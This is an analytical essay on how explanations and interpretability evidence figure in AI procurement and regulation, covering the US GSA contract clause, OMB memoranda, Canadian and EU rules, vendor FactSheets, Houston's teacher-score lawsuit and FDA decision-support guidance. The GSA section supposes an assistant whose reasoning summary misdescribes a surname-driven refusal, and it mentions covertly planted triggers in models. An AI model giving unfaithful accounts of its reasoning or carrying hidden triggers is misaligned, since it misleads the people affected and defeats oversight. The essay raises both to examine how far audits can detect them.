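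Bracic and colleagues tested the effect of one form of documentation, information about an AI's training data. People were 11.9 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if they were told the AI had learned from data representative of the US population than if they were told nothing about the data. Learning that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy made no significant difference compared with no information. People responded to favorable information rather than to disclosure itself, and they might well treat a report on a model's internals the same way.

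Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, had a similar effect, raising the chance of choosing a visit by 11.1 percentage points. In a study of 340 US patients, Zhu and colleagues tested labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by a health care provider and the AI's added value each made patients 13.3 to 17.9 percent more likely to accept the device. None of the eight kinds of information they varied described how the model reached its results. Mechanistic evidence may therefore influence patients mainly by helping a product win approval, without patients ever hearing about the evidence.

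## What do governments require AI vendors to explain?

A government that buys an AI product can require an explanation in the contract. Governments mostly require documents, and one US draft would also require a written record of the steps between a question and an answer. They check products mainly by testing outputs. None of the contract terms and purchasing rules described below requires mechanistic evidence, and US policy discourages agencies from demanding the model weights they would need to gather that evidence themselves.

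### A detailed American draft

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use to buy goods and services. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for all of its contracts for AI capabilities. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is mostly about who owns and protects government data, but a few unusually specific paragraphs deal with explanation.

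These paragraphs applied to any system that used reasoning, retrieval or agentic processes to produce an output, which covers most current chatbots. The system had to summarise its intermediate steps, including its actions and "decision points". It also had to give a reason for each routing decision, which is a choice of which model handles a request. (Vendors often send easy requests to cheaper models.) Finally, it had to provide direct links and relevant excerpts for anything it looked up.

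Agencies could also request documentation of the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters", its known biases and limitations, and the methods the vendor used to test for ideological bias. However, vendors only had to supply "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a vendor that had never studied its model's internals would not have had to do so. If a vendor had already published such a study, it might have had to include it if the agency needed it to judge compliance.

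The draft gave the government more power to test outputs. Agencies could run their own automated benchmarks on the deployed system at any time, and the vendor had to supply the tools. The government did not have to reveal its test data or methods. Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to train for, but it can also leave a vendor with little idea why its system failed.

Vendors update their models often, and evidence about an old version may not hold for a new one. GSA wanted vendors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to both versions at the same time, for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 before a minor one. That is long enough to rerun a benchmark, though perhaps not to repeat a detailed study of the model's internals. If a change materially increased bias or weakened safeguards, vendors also had to report it within seven days of identifying it and describe how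 they had evaluated it.

### What would satisfy the clause?

Suppose a welfare office buys an assistant built on a large language model, and a caseworker asks it whether a family qualifies for housing support. The assistant sends the question to its larger model, looks up two pages of regulations, reasons for a while and answers no, because the family's income is over the limit.

The vendor can easily document the lookup because its software logs which pages the assistant opened. The caseworker can then get the links and excerpts and check the income limit. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links like these helped people reject wrong answers, although people seldom opened them. The log records what the assistant read but not how much any passage influenced the answer.

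The routing decision is just as easy to record, but the reason for it may be trivial. "The request was too long for the smaller model" would be a complete and accurate rationale, but it would not help the family understand why the larger model turned them down.

The summary of the reasoning is much harder to get right. The vendor would probably have a language model write it, perhaps by condensing the assistant's own chain of thought. The summary might describe the assistant comparing the household's income with the limit and finding it too high. That includes an action and a decision point, so it appears to comply. But if the family's foreign surname had pushed the model towards a refusal, and the model then wrote reasoning to support one, the summary would match the written reasoning and still be wrong about what produced the answer.

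GSA's draft did not define a decision point or set a test of faithfulness, so it had no way to detect summaries that misdescribed a model's computation. It did require systems to be truthful when users asked for factual information, but a model could describe every regulation correctly and still produce such summaries.

The agency could use its right to run benchmarks to find some unfaithful summaries. If income decided the case, lowering the income should change the answer and changing the surname should not. An official could run hundreds of these comparisons without access to the model's weights. But they only catch influences that someone thinks to test, and they can show that a summary is wrong but not what the model did instead.

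The record would still be useful. If the assistant had relied on an outdated regulation, the links would let the caseworker spot the mistake in a minute.

### What became of the draft

After objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version of its proposed AI contract clause on June 17, 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft applied only to language models that process government data and exempted those embedded in common products such as word processors. It also stated that contractors did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, a protection missing from the March draft. A vendor could still volunteer a report on its model's internals, but the clause would give the agency no right to check that report against the weights.

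GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final clause at the end of September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause is a class deviation, a policy that GSA can apply to new contracts while formal rulemaking follows. It became mandatory on October 19.

The government kept its right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. It can now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. According to *‘Hallelujah’*, Will's (2026) follow-up article on reactions to the clause, contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request. Will's summary of the final terms does not mention the record of intermediate steps or the exemption for model weights, so it is unclear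 whether either survived.

GSA also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system when the government terminates an order for cause. The cap is 25 percent of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Between March and October, GSA made concessions on scope and liability, but it kept its power to test outputs and widened its power to suspend a model.

### Why vendors objected

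Many contractors build their products on another company's model and may see little more of its workings than their customers do. The June draft required disclosure of intermediate steps. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such contractors cannot compel this disclosure. The draft also overrode a contractor's other commercial agreements, so a contractor could break its government contract because its model provider's standard terms ruled out what the government demanded.

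The Coalition asked for a safe harbour that would protect contractors from liability when a model provider refused to change its terms or disclose proprietary information. The concern is fair, especially for a small firm with no bargaining power over a large AI company. But the safe harbour would have made the requirement nearly voluntary for model providers, because a provider that refused to cooperate could have released every contractor using its model from the duty to explain it.

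GSA's final clause falls somewhere in between. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause still takes precedence over conflicting commercial terms, but contractors demonstrate compliance partly through attestations from subcontractors and records of their own due diligence. An attestation gives the agency someone to hold responsible if things go wrong, but it may not provide any new information about the model.

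Vendors also worried about cost. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, asked GSA to reduce compliance burdens and phase the clause in (PSC, 2026). It also objected that contractors could not realistically pass the clause's terms on to developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers may have no contract with the vendor. Yet an agency could examine an open-weight model's internals without anyone's permission. Rules that rely on paperwork can therefore favour a closed model with extensive documentation over an open one that independent researchers can examine directly.

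GSA partly accepted this kind of argument. Nvidia had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause passes its terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. But Palantir had called on GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, told Will that parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

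Vendors have the strongest case for secrecy when it comes to weights, because a competitor that obtained them could run the model itself. Documentation is less sensitive, and the March draft already barred the government from releasing a vendor's confidential documents unless the law required it. A similar promise could cover weights, but a leak would do far more damage, so an agency would need much better security to make the promise credible.

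### The White House memoranda

GSA was carrying out policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 cover AI in general. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and sets extra requirements for high-impact uses, where an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and give people harmed by a decision human review and a chance to appeal.

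When an agency lacks access to a product's code, model or data, OMB says it must test the product another way, such as by querying the system and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Black-box access is therefore enough to meet the testing requirement, even for a high-impact use.

M-25-22, which covers buying, requires agencies to write contracts that protect government data, prevent dependence on one vendor and let agencies keep monitoring the product. Vendors have cited this memorandum in criticizing GSA. The Coalition quoted its call for "clear and specific requirements" when complaining that the June draft was vague about which contracts it covered.

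M-26-04, from December 2025, deals specifically with language models and implements a presidential order against ideological bias in AI. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the model. They can ask for more detail about training and evaluations if they need it. But OMB tells them to avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, and GSA's June exemption is consistent with that advice.

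None of the three memoranda sets a standard for how faithful an explanation must be.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not vendors. When a department automates all or part of an administrative decision, it must give the person affected a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached that decision. Its duties are stricter for systems with a greater potential impact. To explain its decisions, a department must understand the product well enough, which gives it a reason to demand information from the vendor.

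The Canadian government also keeps the right to access and test proprietary systems when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case. It can authorise outside experts to review them, subject to safeguards against disclosure. Canada thus limits who can see trade secrets, whereas GSA's June draft let vendors withhold them. The right of access seems to cover a model's weights, at least if the vendor delivers the model to the department. It is less clear how the right would work for a commercial language model that the department only queries over the internet. The Directive doesn't specify what an examiner should look for inside a model.

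The European Commission's voluntary model clauses, described in the first section, combine both approaches. They provide for documents for the agency and optional help in explaining decisions to the people affected, as well as audits.

| Instrument | What must be explained | To whom, and when | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's March 2026 draft | Intermediate steps, routing and sources; existing documentation of the system's logic | The agency: steps in the system's outputs and audit trail, documents on request | Its own automated benchmarks, at any time |
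| OMB's M-26-04 | Permitted uses; how the developer built and tested the model | The agency, as part of the purchase | Vendor documents and user feedback, without demanding weights |
| EU model clauses | How to interpret outputs; optionally, the reasons for individual decisions | The agency; affected people, with the supplier's help, when the agency requests it | Technical documentation and audits |
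| Canada's Directive | How and why a decision was made | The person affected, with stricter duties for higher-impact systems | Access to proprietary components for audits, investigations and court cases |

In the housing example, GSA's draft would have given the caseworker a record of the assistant's steps but would not have required the caseworker to share it with the family. In Canada, a federal department making the same decision would have to give the family an explanation. But the family might have no way to check that explanation, like the participants in the German experiment on fairness.

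### Claims about what a model lacks

GSA wants AI systems to lack certain properties. Under the March draft, contractors could not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a system's outputs. The final clause drops that ban, but the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what this meant and that people could interpret it very differently. Until GSA defines the term, no evidence, mechanistic or behavioural, can show that a model is free of such content.

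Covert tampering is easier to define. When GSA published the June draft, it asked whether the clause adequately addressed foreign-controlled models, where changes "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions", Crowell & Moring report. A planted trigger would be one such change, and a benchmark could easily miss it if only a rare phrase activates it. The draft addressed this risk by requiring contractors to use, as much as they could, models developed and run by US-incorporated companies free of foreign control. An agency can verify where a company is incorporated far more easily than it can rule out a trigger, but an American company's model could contain one too, for example if someone had tampered with its training data.

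The final clause does not require contractors to pass the foreign-control requirements down to the developer of a "fully open model", whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public. A model with only its weights public does not qualify, even though weights are the main thing a researcher needs for mechanistic work. GSA may have made the exception because anyone can inspect a fully open model, or simply because its developer often has no contract through which to accept the terms. The exception does not require anyone to inspect the model.

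## Is there evidence that explanations change what governments buy?

There is very little evidence that explanations change what governments buy, and none of it comes from records of who won a contract. Research on public buyers mostly covers an earlier stage, when governments ask vendors how their products work. Vendors tend to reveal little, and many officials can't judge the answers. This research concerns documentation and test results, not mechanistic evidence. Houston's school district is the best-documented case of a government giving up a score that nobody could check. It stopped buying the product before a court ruled on it, and the district's reasons are unclear.

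### What vendors write when a city asks

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote a form called the AI FactSheet for public agencies to send to vendors. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics including training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies use it, and the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed sheets. In *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

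Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true, so a detailed but false answer could have scored a 3.

Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting a 3. On training data, 22 sheets got a 1, ten got a 2, and seven got a 3 for a full answer. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". A better answer, which still got only a 2, named old project files from city permitting departments but didn't name the cities.

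Answers about performance gave just as little information. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without a number. Other vendors gave a number, such as 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test. No vendor reported results on a public data set, so an agency comparing two products could not tell whether the higher score came from an easier test.

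Vendors withheld behavioural evidence as much as documentation, which suggests that the problem is voluntary self-reporting in general rather than a special difficulty in explaining AI.

### Why they disclose so little

Many vendors treat the sheet as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, which makes sense because customers may first hear of it through the registry. Some vendors answered the question about performance with time savings, including a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A city would want to know that, but also how many of the reports were wrong.

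Vendors also worry about who else will read the sheet, because they assume anything they send a government may become public through a records request. Small firms often have no legal staff to advise them on what is safe to disclose. A product executive at a survey-analysis company refused to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge".

Other vendors don't know the answers because they build on larger companies' models, a problem contractors also raised about GSA's draft clause. Such a firm may be willing to explain its product and still leave half the form blank.

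One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that in state and local government, "the more you share", the "better opportunity you'll have". This is the closest the interviews come to evidence that explanations help win contracts, but it is one person's impression. That person runs a one-person company selling an AI governance platform, so openness is close to being the product. The same vendor also warned that a disclosure "could get right into your competitor's hands". If both beliefs are true, a sensible vendor would share more in private meetings than on a public form.

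Some buyers don't ask how a product works. A finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to hear how the product would solve the city's problem. That is reasonable for software that sorts maintenance requests, but less so for a fraud model. Other officials cared a great deal. An AI programme manager in a city of more than 500,000 people was always thinking about training data because of the risks that AI poses to women and people of colour. The interviewees came from coalition members and agencies already evaluating or using AI, so typical buyers may be less interested.

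Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the sheet to start a conversation, not rely on it to assess a product. One vendor wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". That is useless as evidence, but an official's obvious next question is who reviews what. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it, and the two sides then worked on the system together. Conversations like these could well change what a city buys, but the researchers didn't track purchases, so their study can't show whether any did.

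### Buyers who can't judge the answers

Cities had little information about their AI long before the FactSheet. Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests to 42 US agencies for a study published in 2018. Kuehnert and colleagues summarise the study as finding that governments consistently lacked basic facts about the systems they were using, including the training data and the inputs used to make decisions. In a 2025 study of how US cities buy AI, Johnson and colleagues found that agencies struggled to interpret what vendors wrote on forms like the FactSheet, which should have helped fill these gaps.

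For *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues asked a Harvard research group to find ways a vendor could follow the text of a World Economic Forum checklist for buying AI while defeating its purpose. One way was to say that a model for scoring cancer severity, or a defendant's risk of reoffending, was too complex to explain. An official without training in AI might accept that, but an expert would know that a simple, readable model is often just as accurate and would ask why the vendor hadn't tried one.

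Test results can mislead a non-expert too. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending is right equally often for Black and white defendants, but when it is wrong, it rates Black defendants as too dangerous and white defendants as too safe. A vendor could truthfully report equal accuracy for both groups, and the official might mark the bias requirement as met.

This was an exercise, so we can't tell from it how often vendors behave this way. But it suggests that asking for explanations could lead governments to make worse purchases. If officials can't tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one, as people couldn't in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, they will reward the vendor that writes better.

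For some purchases, the questions are never asked. Zick and colleagues also interviewed officials who had worked with checklists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One described a case management system for welfare claims in which AI decided the order of the cases. The agency hadn't set out to buy AI, so nothing triggered the AI checks. In another city, a vendor used cameras and AI to study parking in a neighbourhood with a history of over-policing, and the contract was too small to require the full purchasing process.

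### Houston's secret teacher scores

Houston's school district paid SAS, a software company, to rate its teachers with a statistical model called EVAAS. It paid $680,000 a year, according to a blog post by Ravitch (2016), a critic of such ratings. The model compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A teacher whose students fell 4.2 points short of that average, with a standard error of 2, would score −2.1. Teachers who scored −2 or below counted as ineffective, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of them. In each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, 20 to 25 percent of these teachers left.

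SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their main claim, that the district denied them due process by using scores they had no way to challenge.

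A public school that dismisses a teacher has to give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers, whose employer had fired them for drug use after their urine samples were destroyed. The controllers knew the laboratory's general testing procedures and had been able to question its director, but an appeals court ruled that this wasn't enough because they could not have the samples tested themselves.

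Houston's school district gave teachers a general description of the scoring method and a list of the students linked to them, but the teachers could not recalculate their scores. Their own expert could not do so either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. Because each score depended on other teachers' data, verifying one score required the data behind all of them.

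The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had followed its own method correctly and used the right data, which is narrower than requiring an explanation. The district won on the separate question of whether a correct score reflected good teaching. The judge rejected the claims that the scores were irrational, vague and a violation of equal protection, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So a crude score that teachers could check might have survived.

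The Houston case has limited implications for modern AI because an agency with a language model's weights, inputs and exact settings could rerun a decision and get the same or nearly the same answer without anyone understanding why the model gave it. Rerunning the decision might satisfy the judge's concern about miscalculation, and it would require white-box access but no interpretability evidence.

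The opinion was not a final judgment, and the two sides settled that October. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores as grounds for dismissal. The American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the winning side, describes the ban as lasting as long as a teacher can't independently test or challenge the score. SAS never had to reveal its secrets. The judge thought that if a vendor's secrecy is incompatible with due process, the government has to change its policy, and the vendor can keep its code secret.

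### Did secrecy cost SAS the contract?

The contract ended in June 2016, when Houston's school board split 3–3 on renewing it, and the judge did not rule until the following May. These dates don't quite fit the idea that the vendor lost a customer because it wouldn't explain its product.

The lawsuit was two years old by then and could have influenced the vote, but there are other possible reasons. Ravitch credits board members with noticing that five years of scores had not improved the schools, although this is an opponent's commentary and not a record of what they said. Money was also short. *Comparative Growth on STAAR now used for ASPIRE Award calculations*, a Houston Independent School District notice to staff, explains that the district had cut its own funding for the teacher bonuses that used the scores. The district also told the court that it was still considering its options for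 such models, including EVAAS, which suggests that it had not rejected the product for being secret.

The district did replace EVAAS with a simpler measure when it calculated the bonuses. This measure ranks each student against others in the district who started from the same test score, and a teacher's result is the median rank of the class. The method is easy to follow, though a teacher would still need other students' scores to check the result. The district already used this measure for other evaluations, so it may have chosen it for convenience.

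The district also kept removing teachers after it lost the secret score. It switched to overall appraisal ratings, and 65.3 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective in 2015–16 left, according to a Houston Independent School District (2016) report on staff retention. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 20 to 25 percent because the district had changed its definition of ineffective.

Meanwhile, the state of Texas kept buying from SAS. The Texas Education Agency's *Amendment to Standard Contract* (2015) renewed the state's contract with the company until the end of 2016, more than a year after the Houston teachers sued. The agency's *Amendment to Standard Contract* (2014) shows that this contract covered EVAAS. One possible reason for the difference is that Houston used the scores to end teachers' employment, which gave them a constitutional claim. The same secrecy poses less legal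 risk to an agency that uses a score only for research or advice.

The Houston case therefore shows that a government can be sued over a score, and lose the use of it, because the people affected can't check the score. We can't tell from one case how often that happens. Other courts had recently rejected challenges to similar scores in Florida and Tennessee, including a Tennessee system that SAS also built, but those challenges were mainly about whether the scores were rational.

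### Does interpretability win customers?

Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, made the commercial case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay. He argued that opacity keeps AI out of some markets. The law requires mortgage lenders, for example, to explain their decisions, and Amodei called the inability to see inside models "literally a legal blocker". He also wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries where customers value explanations highly.

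Anthropic has funded a mechanistic interpretability team since its early days and invests in interpretability start-ups, so Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim being true. His essay is also meant to persuade rival companies to spend more on interpretability, and one reason Amodei gives is that they might otherwise lose customers to Anthropic. Neither claim is accompanied by sales figures.

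In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that interpretability research had no commercial value for roughly the first four years, and that some was only now beginning to appear. The host had just asked whether the company's talk of its mission was all marketing, so saying that the research had earned nothing helped his case.

Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business. Even if that is right, safety covers much more than interpretability. A bank might choose Anthropic's model because it refuses dangerous requests or writes good code, without asking about interpretability research on the model.

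The claim about legal barriers is more believable, since a product that can't legally be used won't sell. But mechanistic evidence wouldn't necessarily open those markets. A lender that must give reasons can use a model simple enough to understand directly, so a legal duty to explain could just as easily lead customers to a vendor with a small, simple model as to one that has studied a large model in depth.

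Anthropic could test its own claim fairly easily by going through the bids it won and lost, marking those where the customer asked how the model worked, and checking whether it won a larger share of those after it had interpretability findings to show. A rise in total sales would not show whether the findings helped. Anthropic would also need to allow for price and the quality of its models at the time, because both can change a great deal within a year.

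### A study that could settle it

None of the research above isolates the effect of interpretability evidence on contract awards. The easiest way to start would be to take the 39 FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues have already scored and look up how many government contracts each vendor later won. With only 39 vendors, this would probably detect only a fairly strong correlation, of about 0.4 or more. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because a large company can afford both a good sales team and staff to complete the FactSheets properly.

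A conjoint experiment with the officials who evaluate bids would be more informative. Each official would compare two invented bids for a fraud-detection model and recommend one or neither. The bids would vary at random in price, error rate, security certification, references from other cities and interpretability evidence. That evidence would have four levels: none, documentation, post-hoc explanations of each decision, and a report on the model's internals. If 400 officials judged eight pairs each, each level would appear in about 1,600 bids, roughly enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference in how often officials choose a bid.

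Two further variations would make the results much more useful. First, some of the evidence should consist of fluent paragraphs with no checkable facts, like many of the real FactSheets. If officials rewarded these as much as documentation with checkable facts, interpretability evidence would be changing purchases without improving them. Second, some of the reports on model internals should contain unfavourable findings, since patients in the experiment by Bracic and colleagues responded to favourable information about training data, not to disclosure itself.

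The second variation changes the scoring rules. Agencies usually judge bids against criteria they have set in advance, so an official who is impressed by a report on a model's internals may have no way to give it credit. Half of the officials could get criteria that award 10 of 100 points for explaining how the product works, and the other half could get criteria that don't mention it. If the evidence mattered only to the first group, a government that wanted more of it would know to change its scoring criteria.

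Officials may behave better in a survey than they do with a deadline and a budget, so studies of real tenders are needed too. Researchers could compare federal purchases before and after GSA's AI clause became mandatory, but the clause changed several other rules at the same time, so they wouldn't be able to tell which change caused any difference.

The GovAI Coalition's members could provide a cleaner test. Some may write the FactSheet into their purchasing requirements, while others use it only in early conversations. Researchers could compare each city's tenders before and after it made the form compulsory, using cities that hadn't yet done so as a control. Cities that require the form early are probably more careful buyers anyway, so a randomized experiment would be better. The coalition could pick tenders at random, give the officials running them an independent expert's assessment of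 each bidder's evidence, and see whether different vendors won. This would take many cities or several years, because the governments that Zick and colleagues spoke to were buying only a few AI systems a year. That was in 2024, and the number has probably grown.

Any such study should also follow the contracts through to renewal. Houston's school district used scores from SAS's secret method for years before its board declined to pay for more. Researchers who stopped when the district first signed with SAS would have concluded that secrecy was no obstacle.

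## How do medical regulators treat AI whose workings are not understood?

Medical regulators let companies sell AI that nobody fully understands, mostly on evidence of how well it performs. But in the United States, some software can avoid device regulation if clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. This is the clearest case of an explanation changing market access. The explanation needed is mainly documentation, plus some details about the individual patient. None of the rules below requires mechanistic evidence.

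### Explaining a product out of regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, not a patient. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

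A developer whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without the FDA's permission. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding reading of the law and recommends what a developer should disclose to make independent review possible. The developer should state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients, and should identify the inputs and explain why they matter. The developer should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of any clinical validation. For each patient, the software should show the relevant details and point out anything missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is.

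One of the FDA's examples is a tool for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. The tool uses a patient's age and average daily steps to give the clinician a list of follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test.

| Requirement | How the COPD tool meets it | A change that would make it a device |
|---|---|---|
| No medical images or signals | It uses a daily average of steps | Analysing hourly blood-oxygen readings |
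| Works from medical information | Age and activity are relevant to the disease | Adding genetic data with no established relevance |
| Recommends options to a professional | The clinician gets a list to consider | Sending the list to the patient instead |
| The professional can review the basis | The clinician sees the inputs, the method and their limits | Not disclosing which inputs the tool used |

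The FDA doesn't explain why step counts are not a signal. It treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a signal, but acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and constant sampling. A daily average from an activity tracker is presumably close enough to a single measurement not to count as a signal.

To meet the last requirement, the developer describes how the tool collects and analyses step counts. The tool shows the patient's averages next to those of patients of similar age and disease severity, and flags problems such as days with no data. A clinician who sees that the tracker recorded only two days last week can discount the recommendation.

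Whether software is regulated as a medical device can depend solely on what it discloses to the clinician. The FDA gives two examples of software that searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool is not regulated as a device because it gives the clinician the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it provides neither the reports nor the matching information.

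A large data set doesn't make up for missing disclosure either. In another example, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The developer summarises its performance, but this tool is a device too, because clinicians can't find out which parts of the patient's record it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

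If the mammogram model were a neural network, its developer would probably use a post-hoc explanation to identify the influential variables. The FDA sets no standard for how faithful such an explanation must be to the model. The agency may never see the explanation, because developers make the first judgement about whether their own software qualifies.

The exemption also assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons will use their own judgement. The apartment-price experiments cast some doubt on this, because people who could see the formula were often worse at correcting its mistakes. The FDA recommends usability testing in some cases, and these tests should include some wrong recommendations.

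### What changed from 2022

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington, which quotes Makary, concluded that the revision was not a fundamental shift.

The biggest change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022, the FDA required a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if no other would be clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining criteria. For example, a tool could recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent hospital stays. The policy also covers some risk scores, such as a prediction of future heart disease, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours.

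The FDA has only chosen not to enforce its device rules for single-recommendation software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, goes further and describes such software as potentially outside the device definition. DLA Piper's *FDA updates its Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidances* (2026) points out that the agency can reverse its choice for one product or a whole category. A developer relying on that choice therefore has less security than one whose software meets all four criteria.

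The FDA also changed its reason for regulating software used in urgent decisions. It previously held that such software did more than recommend, but now says that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A sepsis alarm is a device under either reason, but the new one is more sensible because an explanation can't protect a patient if the clinician has no time to read it. The agency now tells developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading clinicians.

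Covington notes that the revision leaves developers of AI products uncertain, because the FDA doesn't explain how a medical chatbot for clinicians could qualify. A chatbot that quotes the guideline passages it retrieved would at least give the clinician something to review. One that answers from its training alone would probably have trouble qualifying, because it can't reliably identify the sources of its answer.

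### Software that the FDA does review

AI that reads scans doesn't qualify for the exemption, no matter how well its developer explains it. To get most such products cleared, a company must show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market.

*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. It grouped the products by the type of explanation they showed clinicians, and the largest group showed none. Products that did offer an explanation usually showed the location of a suspected problem, for example with a box or a heat map. Five products described findings in words, such as calling a lesion "round", five gave measurements, and one showed similar cases from its training data. No product offered counterfactual explanations.

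Most of the unexplained products were triage tools, which made up 59 percent of the total. They flag suspicious scans so that a clinician reads them sooner. By definition they don't mark where a finding is, because software that does belongs to a different category, meant for use while the clinician reads the scan. The FDA clears triage tools mainly on tests of the software by itself. It has had to remind hospitals that triage tools for blocked brain arteries can't rule out a blockage. Adding a heat map might make clinicians more tempted to use them for that purpose, so the lack of explanation isn't simply an oversight.

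The American system therefore largely treats explanation as a substitute for review. If a tool works from patient records and is well explained, its developer may never deal with the FDA. Developers of tools that read scans must deal with the agency, but they don't have to explain how the tools work.

This approach depends on good performance tests. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed what companies submitted before clearance and found gaps in their testing. It also warns that there is little evidence on whether the devices work equally well in other clinical settings.

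### The UK's trial of explanation methods

The UK's main medical device regulations don't address explainability, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) from the MHRA, the country's medicines and devices regulator. The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for testing AI products together with their developers. Four companies completed the pilot, which ran from May 2024 to March 2025. Another company, Lenus Health, withdrew its tool for predicting risk in COPD patients, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*.

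The pilot tested explanations on OncoFlow, software that prepares breast cancer cases for the meetings where specialists agree on treatment. The software extracts facts from medical reports and matches them to treatment guidelines. The team expected simple hand-written rules to be easier to explain and language models to perform better.

The study used 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from a London hospital trust. A readable, rule-based system could extract dates and numbers but failed at harder tasks, such as linking a tumour's characteristics to other findings in differently formatted reports. It also failed at matching patients to treatments, so it was not a realistic alternative to a language model. The final language model setup extracted the relevant information with up to 90 percent accuracy.

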